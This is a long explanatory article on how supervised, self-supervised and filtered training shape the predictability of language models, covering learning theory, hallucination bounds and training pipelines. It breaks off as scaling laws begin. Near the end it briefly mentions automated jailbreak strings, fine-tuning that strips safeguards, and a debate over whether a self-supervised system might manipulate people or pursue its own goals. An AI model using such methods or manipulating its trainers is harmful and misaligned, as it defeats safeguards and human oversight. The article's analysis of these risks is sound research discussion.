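# Supervised, unsupervised and filtered training of AI models, and how far each lets people predict behaviour

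## The kinds of training, and what it means to predict a model's behaviour

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program, not a person, sets these numbers by repeatedly giving the model examples, measuring how far each output is from a target, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The trainers choose the examples, the targets and the measure of error, and the model's behaviour results from this process. How well people can predict that behaviour depends partly on where the targets came from, and textbooks classify the kinds of training on that basis.

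Supervised learning is any training on examples whose desired outputs somebody supplied or chose for the purpose. For example, someone might collect ten thousand photographs of animals and attach the correct answer, called a label, to each: "cat" or "dog". They train the model until its answers match the labels, hoping that it will also name the animal in a new photograph.

Unsupervised learning uses no labels, so the model learns the structure of the data itself. In clustering, the classic example, an algorithm sorts the same photographs, without their labels, into groups of similar images. The groups may be cats and dogs, but they may equally be indoor and outdoor pictures, since nothing in the data records which division people had in mind.

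Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which a model learns to predict one part of the data from the rest. For example, it might see "the cat sat on the" and have to predict "mat". No one has to label the data, so the training set can grow as large as the supply of text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained this way, to predict the next word.

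Researchers have alternated between favouring unsupervised and supervised training. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way to train networks of many layers, which had mostly been too hard to train until then. They trained each layer in turn, without labels, to model the output of the layer below, and used labels only for a final adjustment. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group first presented in 2009, was large enough to make the unsupervised step unnecessary. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won its annual contest with a network that learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs alone. OpenAI returned to unsupervised training followed by supervised training in 2018. Its GPT-1 model first learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained on a smaller labelled set for each task,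 such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its successors kept the first step and made it thousands of times larger.

### Two kinds of training, one loss

Predicting the next word and classifying labelled photographs use the same measure of error, cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the loss on that token is 0.69. If it gives "Paris" 0.9, the loss is 0.11, the same as for a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat.

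Training on a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, minimises the average of these losses:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on pairs of prompts and desired responses. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it minimises

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) presents the two objectives as likelihoods to maximise, which is equivalent to minimising the negative log-likelihood. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a model that takes images as well as text and is also fine-tuned to minimise the mean cross-entropy over the response tokens.

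The K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models (2026) writes in *K2-Horizon* that "each token is a label for the context before it". On that view, a web page is already a labelled dataset, with thousands of labels that its writer supplied unknowingly. The team therefore left most of the machine-written mathematics in its training text unchecked, reasoning that a line such as "2+2=5" is one wrong label among many correct ones.

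The remaining technical difference is which tokens count towards the loss. In ordinary next-word training every token is a target, while in fine-tuning usually only the response counts, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to write the user's half of the conversation. Even this difference no longer always holds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) formatted an entire intermediate stage of about 100 billion tokens as instructions and responses and applied the loss only to the responses. Conversely, the K2 Team took conversations from an earlier fine-tuning set, rendered them as plain text in dozens of different layouts, and put the resulting 32 million documents into the first stage of training.

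The two kinds still differ in who chose the targets, and why. Someone who wrote a forum post in 2014 chose the words to win an argument, while a developer who commissions an answer to "How do I reset my router?" chooses it as a pattern for the model to copy. But this difference too is a matter of degree, because developers now commission much of their "raw" text. The K2 Team had other models write roughly 10 trillion tokens for its first training stage, some of them specifically to show behaviours such as planning or weighing alternatives. The old two-way division therefore fits modern language models poorly, and they are better described by their training regime, meaning the combination of objective, data and order of stages.

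The purpose of the targets matters for predicting a model's behaviour. A demonstration shows what the trainers wanted the model to do with similar prompts, and anyone can compare the finished model's behaviour with it. Web text does not show what the trainers wanted, and no one has read more than a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in training. Neither kind of target determines what the model will do with a prompt unlike any in its training.

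### The stages of a current language model

Developers build a language model in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. Few document the whole sequence. Two exceptions are the K2 Team, whose largest model has 375 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, together with the data for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

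Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict a very large body of text, including web pages, academic papers and computer code, and gets most of its knowledge this way. For Olmo 3, building the base model took more than 90 per cent of the computing.

Midtraining continues with the same objective on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues mixed good web pages with mathematics problems, code and question-and-answer sets. About 6 per cent of the mix was instruction data of the kind used in fine-tuning, and about 8 per cent was worked reasoning. The stage added less than 2 per cent to the tokens that the 7-billion-parameter model had seen, yet the model's average score on a group of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8, so a stage's size is a poor guide to its influence. The length and contents of midtraining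 vary between models. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple's model had a midtraining stage of 1 trillion tokens after 6.3 trillion of pretraining, and that Zamba-v1 used a mixture in which 60 per cent was ordinary pretraining data.

The result is a base model, which continues text. If someone types a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training covers the later steps that turn it into an assistant, usually including supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, most of which people no longer write. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team collected prompts, had other language models generate most of the reasoning and answers, and then discarded responses with wrong code, endless repetition or mentions of other AI developers. They also removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, presumably because some of the models that wrote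 it came from Chinese companies. The team chose these training targets by filtering, and could filter only for traits they had thought of.

Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. To get a clear contrast, the team took the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model.

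In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of being given target text. A checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the Olmo 3 version, a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and the model's update depends on how each response compares with the average for its group. Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are right. The average is 0.25, so training makes the two right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The trainers have specified which results count as success but not how the model reaches them, so more of its behaviour is left to predict.

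| Stage | What the model trains on | Ettinger and colleagues: Olmo 3 Think | K2 Team: K2-Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, papers, code | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text, problems, instructions, long documents | 100 billion tokens, then 50 to 100 billion more for long documents | About 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with desired responses | About 2.25 million examples | 330 billion tokens, as the last stage |
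| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse responses | 200,000 pairs | None |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own scored responses | About 105,000 prompts | Five subject areas trained separately, before fine-tuning |

The order of the training stages can also vary. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first, producing a separate specialist model for each of five areas, such as search and scientific reasoning. It then merged the specialists into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning to repair gaps found in testing.

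### Filtering the raw data

Data filtering means removing chosen material from a training set before the model is trained on it. Developers use three main methods, and Ettinger and colleagues used all three on the web portion of Olmo 3's training data. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The team first used rules to remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 per cent of the original number.

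The team then removed exact duplicates, which made up two thirds of the remaining pages. To find near-copies, such as the same article under two different website headers, it computed a short fingerprint for each document, designed so that similar texts tend to share parts of it. It then compared the likely matches directly. Finally, it deleted long passages that recurred across the collection, keeping at least one copy of each. This left 9.7 billion documents, fewer than 4% of the originals.

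The third method uses a classifier, a small model that scores each page. The team trained theirs on explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of high quality, and ordinary web pages as examples of low quality. They then used the scores to decide how often each page would appear in training. In one illustration from the paper, the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times each. The classifier is trained by supervised learning, so human judgements about good text shape the "unlabelled" corpus before pretraining begins, and a different choice of examples would give a different corpus. The K2 Team, for instance, combined three classifiers and gave each page the highest of its three grades.

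An "unfiltered" corpus has therefore nearly always had some filtering. In experiments that remove a dangerous subject from the training text, "unfiltered" usually means only that the researchers did not apply the filter under study. Both corpora being compared have already had spam and duplicates removed. "Filtered" is just as imprecise, and filtered text can still contain errors. The K2 Team, for example, removed broken and looping documents but deliberately kept wrong answers.

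Outsiders often cannot check any of this. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits what developers disclose about pretraining across 41 model entries. Only 14 came with substantial access to the training code and to the data or equivalent information. For the other 27, developers released the parameters but gave limited access to the rest. The audit normally included only models with an official technical report, so the sample probably leans towards better-documented models.

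### Three things one might want to predict

People can mean different things when they call a model predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's "key validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. The definition sensibly does not require people to anticipate the exact output. Someone who asks a model for an original speech wants to know that it will follow the outline and not insult anyone, without knowing the wording in advance.

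For a single system in use, the paper measures unpredictability as

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the input, s is the system and u is the user. V is the chosen indicator, v is its observed value, and p̂ is a probabilistic forecast of V. S is a penalty that grows as the forecast becomes less accurate, and E averages it over the situations in which people use the system. The minimum is taken over all the predictors that can be built with a given amount of data and computing. Q is the average penalty of the best of these predictors.

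Six imaginary self-driving cars have the same expected performance, 62.5 per cent, but their failures are not equally predictable. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and a simple curve captures the relationship. Car B's depend on fog. For cars C and D, a forecaster needs to know about both the road and the fog, and for E and F simple curves do not work even with both. On a foggy evening, the forecast for car B helps a passenger far more than the 62.5 per cent average, which is almost no help. A more capable forecaster might still find the pattern in car E's failures, so predictability depends on both the system and the predictor.

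Some uncertainty remains however large the budget. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, even the best possible forecast has an average squared error of 0.21. Language models usually generate words by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and the best forecast is a probability. A system can also be predictable without being good, since one that always fails has a Q of zero.

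A company that has fine-tuned a model to answer tax questions may want to predict three things. The first is average performance, the share of thousands of questions that the model answers correctly. The second is the response to a given input, such as whether the model will answer a particular customer's question correctly. The third is side effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour outside the subject of the training data, such as flattering users or helping more readily with fraud. Average performance is the easiest to predict, because it doesn't matter which questions the model gets wrong. Predicting a single response requires knowing how the model handles that particular input.

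The formula largely does not cover side effects that nobody thought to test, because computing Q requires someone to have named the indicator V and collected cases in which to observe it. The averaging also assumes that people know which situations the model will meet in use. When these differ from the situations it was trained on, the difference is called a distribution shift, and even the error guarantees of learning theory generally assume that there is none. The kind of model also matters. A classifier with two labels can only answer "cat" or "dog", however strange the photograph. No list of indicators is ever complete for a language model, because it can produce any text.

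Good results in training are not enough to predict how a model will behave on new inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that many different settings of the parameters can fit the same training data equally well, and that some of them solve the problem in qualitatively different ways. Two models can therefore be indistinguishable on the training data but behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard tests cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems, and that people need a theory of how data shapes a model's internal structure. This is a position paper, and its larger claim rests on argument rather than measurement. It also considers the objections that safety may not require such a theory and that the theory may be unattainable. Without one, people can try to forecast side effects from the data before training,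 or search for them afterwards in an audit, a systematic hunt for unwanted behaviour in the finished model or for its causes in the data.

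## What learning theory guarantees with and without labels

Learning theory is the mathematics of when a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. It gives numerical guarantees for supervised learning. The results for unsupervised learning are weaker, and some of them prove that unlabelled data cannot answer the questions people have.

### The guarantee for a labelled task

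Suppose that a training program picks one function from a finite set H of candidates, each of which assigns "cat" or "dog" to any photograph. The trainers have n labelled photographs, which they drew independently and at random from the source that will also supply the later ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H then satisfies

gap ≤ √[ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

The gap is the difference between a function's error rate on the training photographs and its error rate on the whole source. |H| is the number of candidates, and δ is the chance that the sample was too unrepresentative for the bound to hold.

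Lecture notes from the University of Washington derive a bound of this form in two steps. For a single function chosen in advance, the photographs are a random sample, and the chance that the function's error rate on them differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). But training picks the candidate that did best on the photographs, and it may have done so by luck. Adding up the chances for all the candidates shows that the chance of any of them being off by more than ε is at most 2|H|exp(−2nε²), and setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so that number can be very large without loosening the bound much.

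For example, a model with 100 yes-or-no settings can represent 2¹⁰⁰ functions, so ln|H| is 69.3. With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(73.0 / 20,000), or about 0.06. If the model gets 3 per cent of the training photographs wrong, its true error rate is below about 9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to 2 to the power of 16 billion functions, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. With the same 10,000 photographs, the bound is 745, or 74,500 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the bound to 6 points would take about 1.5 trillion labelled photographs.

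Large networks nevertheless work well on new data. Arora points out in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning* that networks big enough to fit random labels outperform smaller ones. Counting the functions a network could represent must therefore be the wrong way to predict how well it will do on new data.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that theorists have had a better measure for decades. One can give each function h its own weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is small for functions with a large weight. If the weights favour functions with a short description, this term is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where C is the size in bits of the compressed model. The bound therefore depends on the model's compressed size, however many parameters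 the network started with. In an invented example, if a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs compressed to 10 kilobytes, its true error rate would be at most about 15 percentage points above its training error.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* and obtained the first meaningful bounds for pretrained models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. They had to compress the models so severely that the compressed versions wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then found a way to count tokens instead of whole documents as data points, although each token depends on those before it. With far more data points, they could compress less, and they obtained meaningful bounds for LLaMA2-70B,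 a model that people used in practice. The guarantee requires a stated target, here the next token, but it doesn't require human labels. Because the bounds apply to next-token loss, they don't limit how often the model writes something false.

Trainers can get a guarantee more easily by keeping some labelled examples back. If they test the finished model on 10,000 photographs that played no part in its training, there is only one function to consider, so |H| is 1 and the formula gives 1.4 percentage points for a network of any size.

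All these guarantees assume no distribution shift, as other notes from the University of Washington stress. A classifier tested on daytime photographs has no guarantee on photographs taken at night. The guarantees also cover only the labelled task. A company that fine-tunes a model on tax questions can bound the model's error rate on further tax questions from the same customers, but the bound does not show whether the model has begun to flatter them.

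### Networks that pass the same test and fail differently

Models trained in the same way can behave differently on data from outside the training source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of misleading clues in the data, such as the ink markings doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which one skin-cancer classifier relied on. Anyone who knows about the ink can predict that failure, and a retrained model would probably repeat it. With an underspecified procedure, the failures vary from one training run to the next.

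To measure this, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger image collection. It tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, heavily distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

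| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. The ResNet copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones, and a copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the distorted images. Even copies with similar average scores disagreed on individual photographs. Two ResNet copies gave different answers for about half of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with a quarter of the ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

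The size of the effect depends on the type of shift. It was small for changes in brightness, but it also appeared in medical models. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. If a hospital used such a camera, the procedure's published accuracy would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the copy it received.

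### What a low average loss leaves open

A language model's average training loss has two parts. Let p be the true distribution of next tokens and q the model's. For contexts c that occur with frequency p(c),

average loss = Σ p(c) × [ entropy of p in c + divergence of q from p in c ]

The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself. No model can remove it, because many words can follow "She opened the". The divergence is the extra loss from the model's mistakes, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

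The average loss weights each context by its frequency, so it can hide large errors in rare contexts. Suppose that questions about the dose of one unusual drug make up 1 in 100,000 tokens, and that the model's extra loss on them is 5 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The model would have that much extra loss if, for example, it gave a probability of 0.6 per cent to a token whose true probability is 90 per cent. This adds only 0.00005 nats to the average loss, or one part in 40,000 if the average is about 2 nats.

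The model may still be good at these questions, because a trillion tokens of text would contain 10 million tokens on the subject, but the average loss doesn't show whether it is. If a hospital then uses the model only for questions about this drug, the share of contexts about the drug rises from one in 100,000 to all of them, and the full 5 nats count towards the average loss.

More data and a perfect fit would remove this problem, but a model trained without labels could still fail to discover the meaningful factors behind its data, such as the position, colour and size of an object in a picture. Researchers call an internal representation disentangled if changing one such factor changes only one part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone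 cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

Their theorem assumes that two or more independent factors z generate the data x. Under that assumption, there are infinitely many ways to transform z into new factors f(z) such that every new factor depends on every old one, yet f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z. Both sets can therefore generate the same data. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other, and no one can tell from x which set is the real one.

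A simple example is a set of pictures, each showing a dot whose horizontal and vertical positions vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Plotted together, the dots form a round cloud. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two diagonal coordinates that are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so no algorithm can work out from the cloud alone which pair of axes people had in mind. A few labels saying "left" and "right" would help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the impossibility without labels holds even with infinite data, whereas simple supervised methods then converge on the right answer.

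The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have enough structure for some methods to find the right factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. These were small image models, so the results don't carry over directly to language models. Text also has an advantage over these images, because its writers have already named many of the factors that people care about.

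### Why unlabelled training helps at all

Given these results, it may seem surprising that pretraining on raw text produces useful models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* that the puzzle is that trainers optimise one objective but care about another. In supervised learning, a theorem connects the training error to the error people care about. No similar theorem connects predicting web pages to answering questions, and a model trained on pure noise would learn nothing useful.

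Sutskever's answer rests on the fact that prediction and compression are equivalent. A program that gives a token a probability of 1/2 can store it in one bit, and one that gives it 1/8 needs three bits, so better predictions make a smaller file. Now let X be a large set of unlabelled text and Y the data for a task. A good compressor C should satisfy

size of C(X and Y together) ≤ size of C(X) + size of C(Y)

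Y's description gets shorter because X and Y share patterns. If X is a library of French novels and Y is a set of English sentences with French translations, the compressor learns about French from the novels and can then describe the translations more briefly. Unlabelled text helps with a task to the extent that the two share structure, and a better compressor finds more of that structure.

The ideal compressor would replace any data with the shortest program that outputs it. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. No other compressor can beat the ideal one by more than the length of its own code, since the shortest program could include that code. Sutskever says the ideal compressor has low regret, because nobody else could have got much more help from the unlabelled data X. No computer can find the shortest program in general, but he suggests that training a neural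 network is a rough search over programs, and that larger networks search better. As evidence, he cited a 2020 OpenAI model trained to predict the next pixel of an image. As its predictions improved, so did the accuracy of a simple classifier built on its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image.

He conceded that the argument still needs "lots of waving of hands". The guarantee is also relative, since a low-regret learner gets whatever help the unlabelled data contain, which may be none. Nor does the argument identify which patterns the network will use on an unfamiliar input. A forum post, *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, reports another gap raised in questions after the talk. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the order of the data, although that order affects a neural network. The theory therefore leaves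 out something developers rely on when they deliberately choose the order of training stages.

Other researchers have proved more precise results under stronger assumptions. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, studied a learner that first fits a representation to m unlabelled examples, then freezes it and fits a simple predictor on top with n labelled ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its excess error on the task is at most

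√(C_Φ / m) + √(C_Ψ / n)

C_Φ measures the complexity of the possible representations and C_Ψ that of the possible predictors. A learner with labels alone has to learn both the representation and the predictor from the n labelled examples, so its bound depends on their combined complexity. If C_Φ is a million, C_Ψ is 100, and there are a billion unlabelled examples and 10,000 labelled ones, the bound is about 0.13 with pretraining and about 10 without it, which is vacuous.

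The result depends on an "informative" condition, which requires that learning the distribution of the data also reveal the hidden representation, apart from differences that don't matter for the task. Clustered data can satisfy it: if unlabelled photographs fall into two clear groups, a few labels are enough to identify which group is "cat". But Ge and colleagues also give a case in which no amount of unlabelled data helps, because the data form a round cloud, like the dots above, and the task depends on a direction that the cloud doesn't reveal.

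*On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) allows the pretraining data and the task data to come from different sources. Its bound includes the term 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible loss and TV measures the mismatch between the two sources on a scale from 0 to 1. Once TV exceeds 1/4, this term alone is larger than the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. A general web corpus and a specialised set of customer questions could easily differ by that much. Both papers also keep the representation fixed during the labelled stage, while developers usually let fine-tuning change the whole network, so neither result can show what fine-tuning does to behaviour outside the task.

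### Turning generation into a yes-or-no question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) directly links unlabelled training to supervised learning for one kind of behaviour, false statements. It shows that a base model that writes only valid text could also be used to judge whether a given text is valid. If that judgement is hard to learn, the model must make errors when it writes.

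They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The yes-or-no task, called Is-It-Valid, uses a half-and-half mixture of valid training texts and errors picked at random from E. The language model becomes a classifier by a simple rule, which labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's rate of generating errors, err, is then related to this classifier's error rate, err_iiv, by

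err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's own texts that score above the threshold and the share of training texts that do. Earlier, δ meant the chance of an unlucky sample.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid training text it rejects. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model generates these errors at least as often as the classifier accepts them. The rejected training text falls at or below this threshold, and if δ is small, the model must generate about as much text in that range as the training data contain. Valid texts in that range can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the output in that range must be errors.

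For a person's birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and δ is 0.01, at least about 19 per cent of the birthdays the model writes are false.

The theorem assumes that the set of plausible texts is finite and that the training data contain no errors. The second assumption favours the model, since training on errors should generally make it worse. The inequality is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model put too much or too little probability on the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training tends to correct the imbalance.

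Theory also gives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well can be expected to state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. In the newer version, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that shrink slowly as the data grow. In this example, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 per cent with 100 million training examples but only about 8 per cent with a million, less δ in both cases.

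This result is unusually useful for prediction because someone could estimate a minimum error rate before training the model by counting the facts that appear once. The estimate applies to the average, however, and doesn't show which birthdays the model will get wrong.

It also applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never states a falsehood if it answers only from a fixed list and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Post-training could move a language model in that direction, but they argue that current tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model scores better by guessing. They propose telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the model's expected score only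 when it is more than 90 per cent sure.

Theorists also study a more abstract setting, in which a program sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. The usual standard is that the program must stop making errors after some finite time. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, proved that some collections of languages can't be generated by that standard but can be if errors may continue forever, even if the error rate must fall to zero. Their theorems classify what is possible in principle and don't give an error rate for a particular network.

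### Can anyone bound a model's unsafe answers?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that no one can efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a forbidden request. They treat the model as a learner that builds its answer token by token, and count a mistake whenever it departs from the safest answer it could give. Littlestone's dimension is the smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee in the worst case, given a known set of possible safe answers. Other researchers had proved that no fast algorithm can even approximate this number, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that users can't predict the model's safety, and add that attackers can't either. They call this shared difficulty "safety symmetry".

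The mathematical result the paper uses is sound, but its conclusion about safety doesn't follow. The result covers the worst case, showing that no fast method works for every possible set of answers. The sets used to prove it are specially constructed, and the paper gives no evidence that a real model's safe answers resemble them. Counting departures from one preferred answer is also a poor measure of safety, since a refusal in different words may be just as safe. In the paper's demonstration, GPT-4o answered a question about Littlestone's dimension in words very different from the preferred sentence, and the two researchers still judged the answer safe.

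That demonstration consists of one question with a few variations. When given the article containing the preferred sentence, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both began their answers with that sentence, as predicted. This shows that a model can find a sentence in a document it has been given, but it doesn't test the hardness theorem.

A developer can estimate a refusal rate without knowing Littlestone's dimension. Sending the model 10,000 randomly chosen forbidden requests gives the rate to within 1.4 percentage points, by the same formula as for photographs. The estimate holds only for requests of that kind, and attackers look for other kinds, so a worst-case bound would be useful if anyone could compute one. Attackers don't need such a bound either. Spelda and Stritecky cite an automated search that finds strings of text which make models comply with harmful requests. They also cite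 work in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed a model's safeguards. The theorem doesn't cover that method, because it applies only to users who interact with the model through prompts.

### Two early arguments about safety

Before language models became widely used, safety researchers debated whether unsupervised learning would make AI easier to control. Many hoped that future systems would discover human concepts by themselves, so that people could simply tell them what to do. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay on Arbital, the researcher Paul Christiano advised colleagues not to count on this, and to assume only that trainers can make a system good at tasks on which they can give feedback.

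Christiano gives the example of a system that learns to recognise scenes containing people. If it is trained on human labels, a more capable version should match the labellers' judgements more closely, including their mistakes. An unsupervised system might learn which scenes "really" contain people, but no one could know in advance whether it would. The problem is worse for a concept such as "good". Christiano also argued that researchers can experiment with existing methods, and that future systems may well use unsupervised learning for their representations and supervised fine-tuning for their behaviour.

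He reported two opposing replies. Many AI researchers expected that progress in unsupervised learning would let users give instructions in ordinary language and have the system understand them correctly. Christiano thought this hypothesis was very reasonable but did not think people should rely on it. Researchers at MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, mostly thought that unsupervised learning would not solve the problem by default, and were working on what it would need in order to do so.

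Christiano and the AI researchers were both partly right. Language models do understand ordinary instructions, and developers do build them by pretraining and then fine-tuning. But a model can understand an instruction without reliably acting on it, and Christiano's advice to make few assumptions about a model's internal concepts agrees with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

In 2019 Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, made a more hopeful case for a powerful system trained only by self-supervised learning. Such training needs no reward for each task, so the system has no reward to exploit. The system would also absorb human language and customs. If someone asked it how people would be likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it should describe something people would recognise as a cure, not a plan that eliminates the disease by killing everyone.

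Byrnes also considered whether the system might manipulate people into giving it data that were easier to predict. He thought it wouldn't if the trainers fixed the data and their order beforehand. Each training step adjusts the model so that it would have predicted the last example better, and doesn't reward it for influencing the next one.

One critic replied that a system trained on human text would report what people have said about Alzheimer's, not a cure. Finding a cure requires searching through many possibilities, and a powerful search can turn up dangerous plans nobody expected. Byrnes answered that searching is not dangerous in itself. Another commenter worried that, to predict text by people who pursue goals, a model might come to contain something that pursues its own goals.

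Byrnes later became less confident in his argument about manipulation and less enthusiastic about the approach, though he still thought a purely self-supervised system would be safer than one designed to work like a human brain. His case also covers only base models. Today's assistants go through supervised fine-tuning as well, and usually reinforcement learning, which brings back the rewards he wanted to avoid.

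### What the theorems leave out

Christiano and Byrnes were asking what a trained network contains and how it will act, and none of the theorems establishes either. The bound based on compression comes closest, because it depends on the particular network that training produced. To compute it by Wilson's method, a developer trains the model, measures its training loss, compresses it, and puts the file size into the formula. Developers can therefore use the bound to certify a model after training, but not to predict what a planned training run will produce.

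It also does not distinguish between models that differ only in their side effects. Two networks with the same training loss and the same compressed size get the same bound, even if only one of them flatters its users. Wilson attributes the success of large networks to a built-in preference for simple solutions. That may well explain why they do well on average, but several solutions can be about equally simple, and no theorem yet predicts which one training will reach with a given random seed, order of data or fine-tuning set.

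## Measurements across model sizes: predictable loss, less predictable abilities

No theorem predicts what a planned training run will produce, but developers can often forecast its final loss. They train a series of small models, plot each one's loss against the computing it took, and extend the curve to the size they want. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. In its simplest form it is

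L(C) = aCᵇ + c

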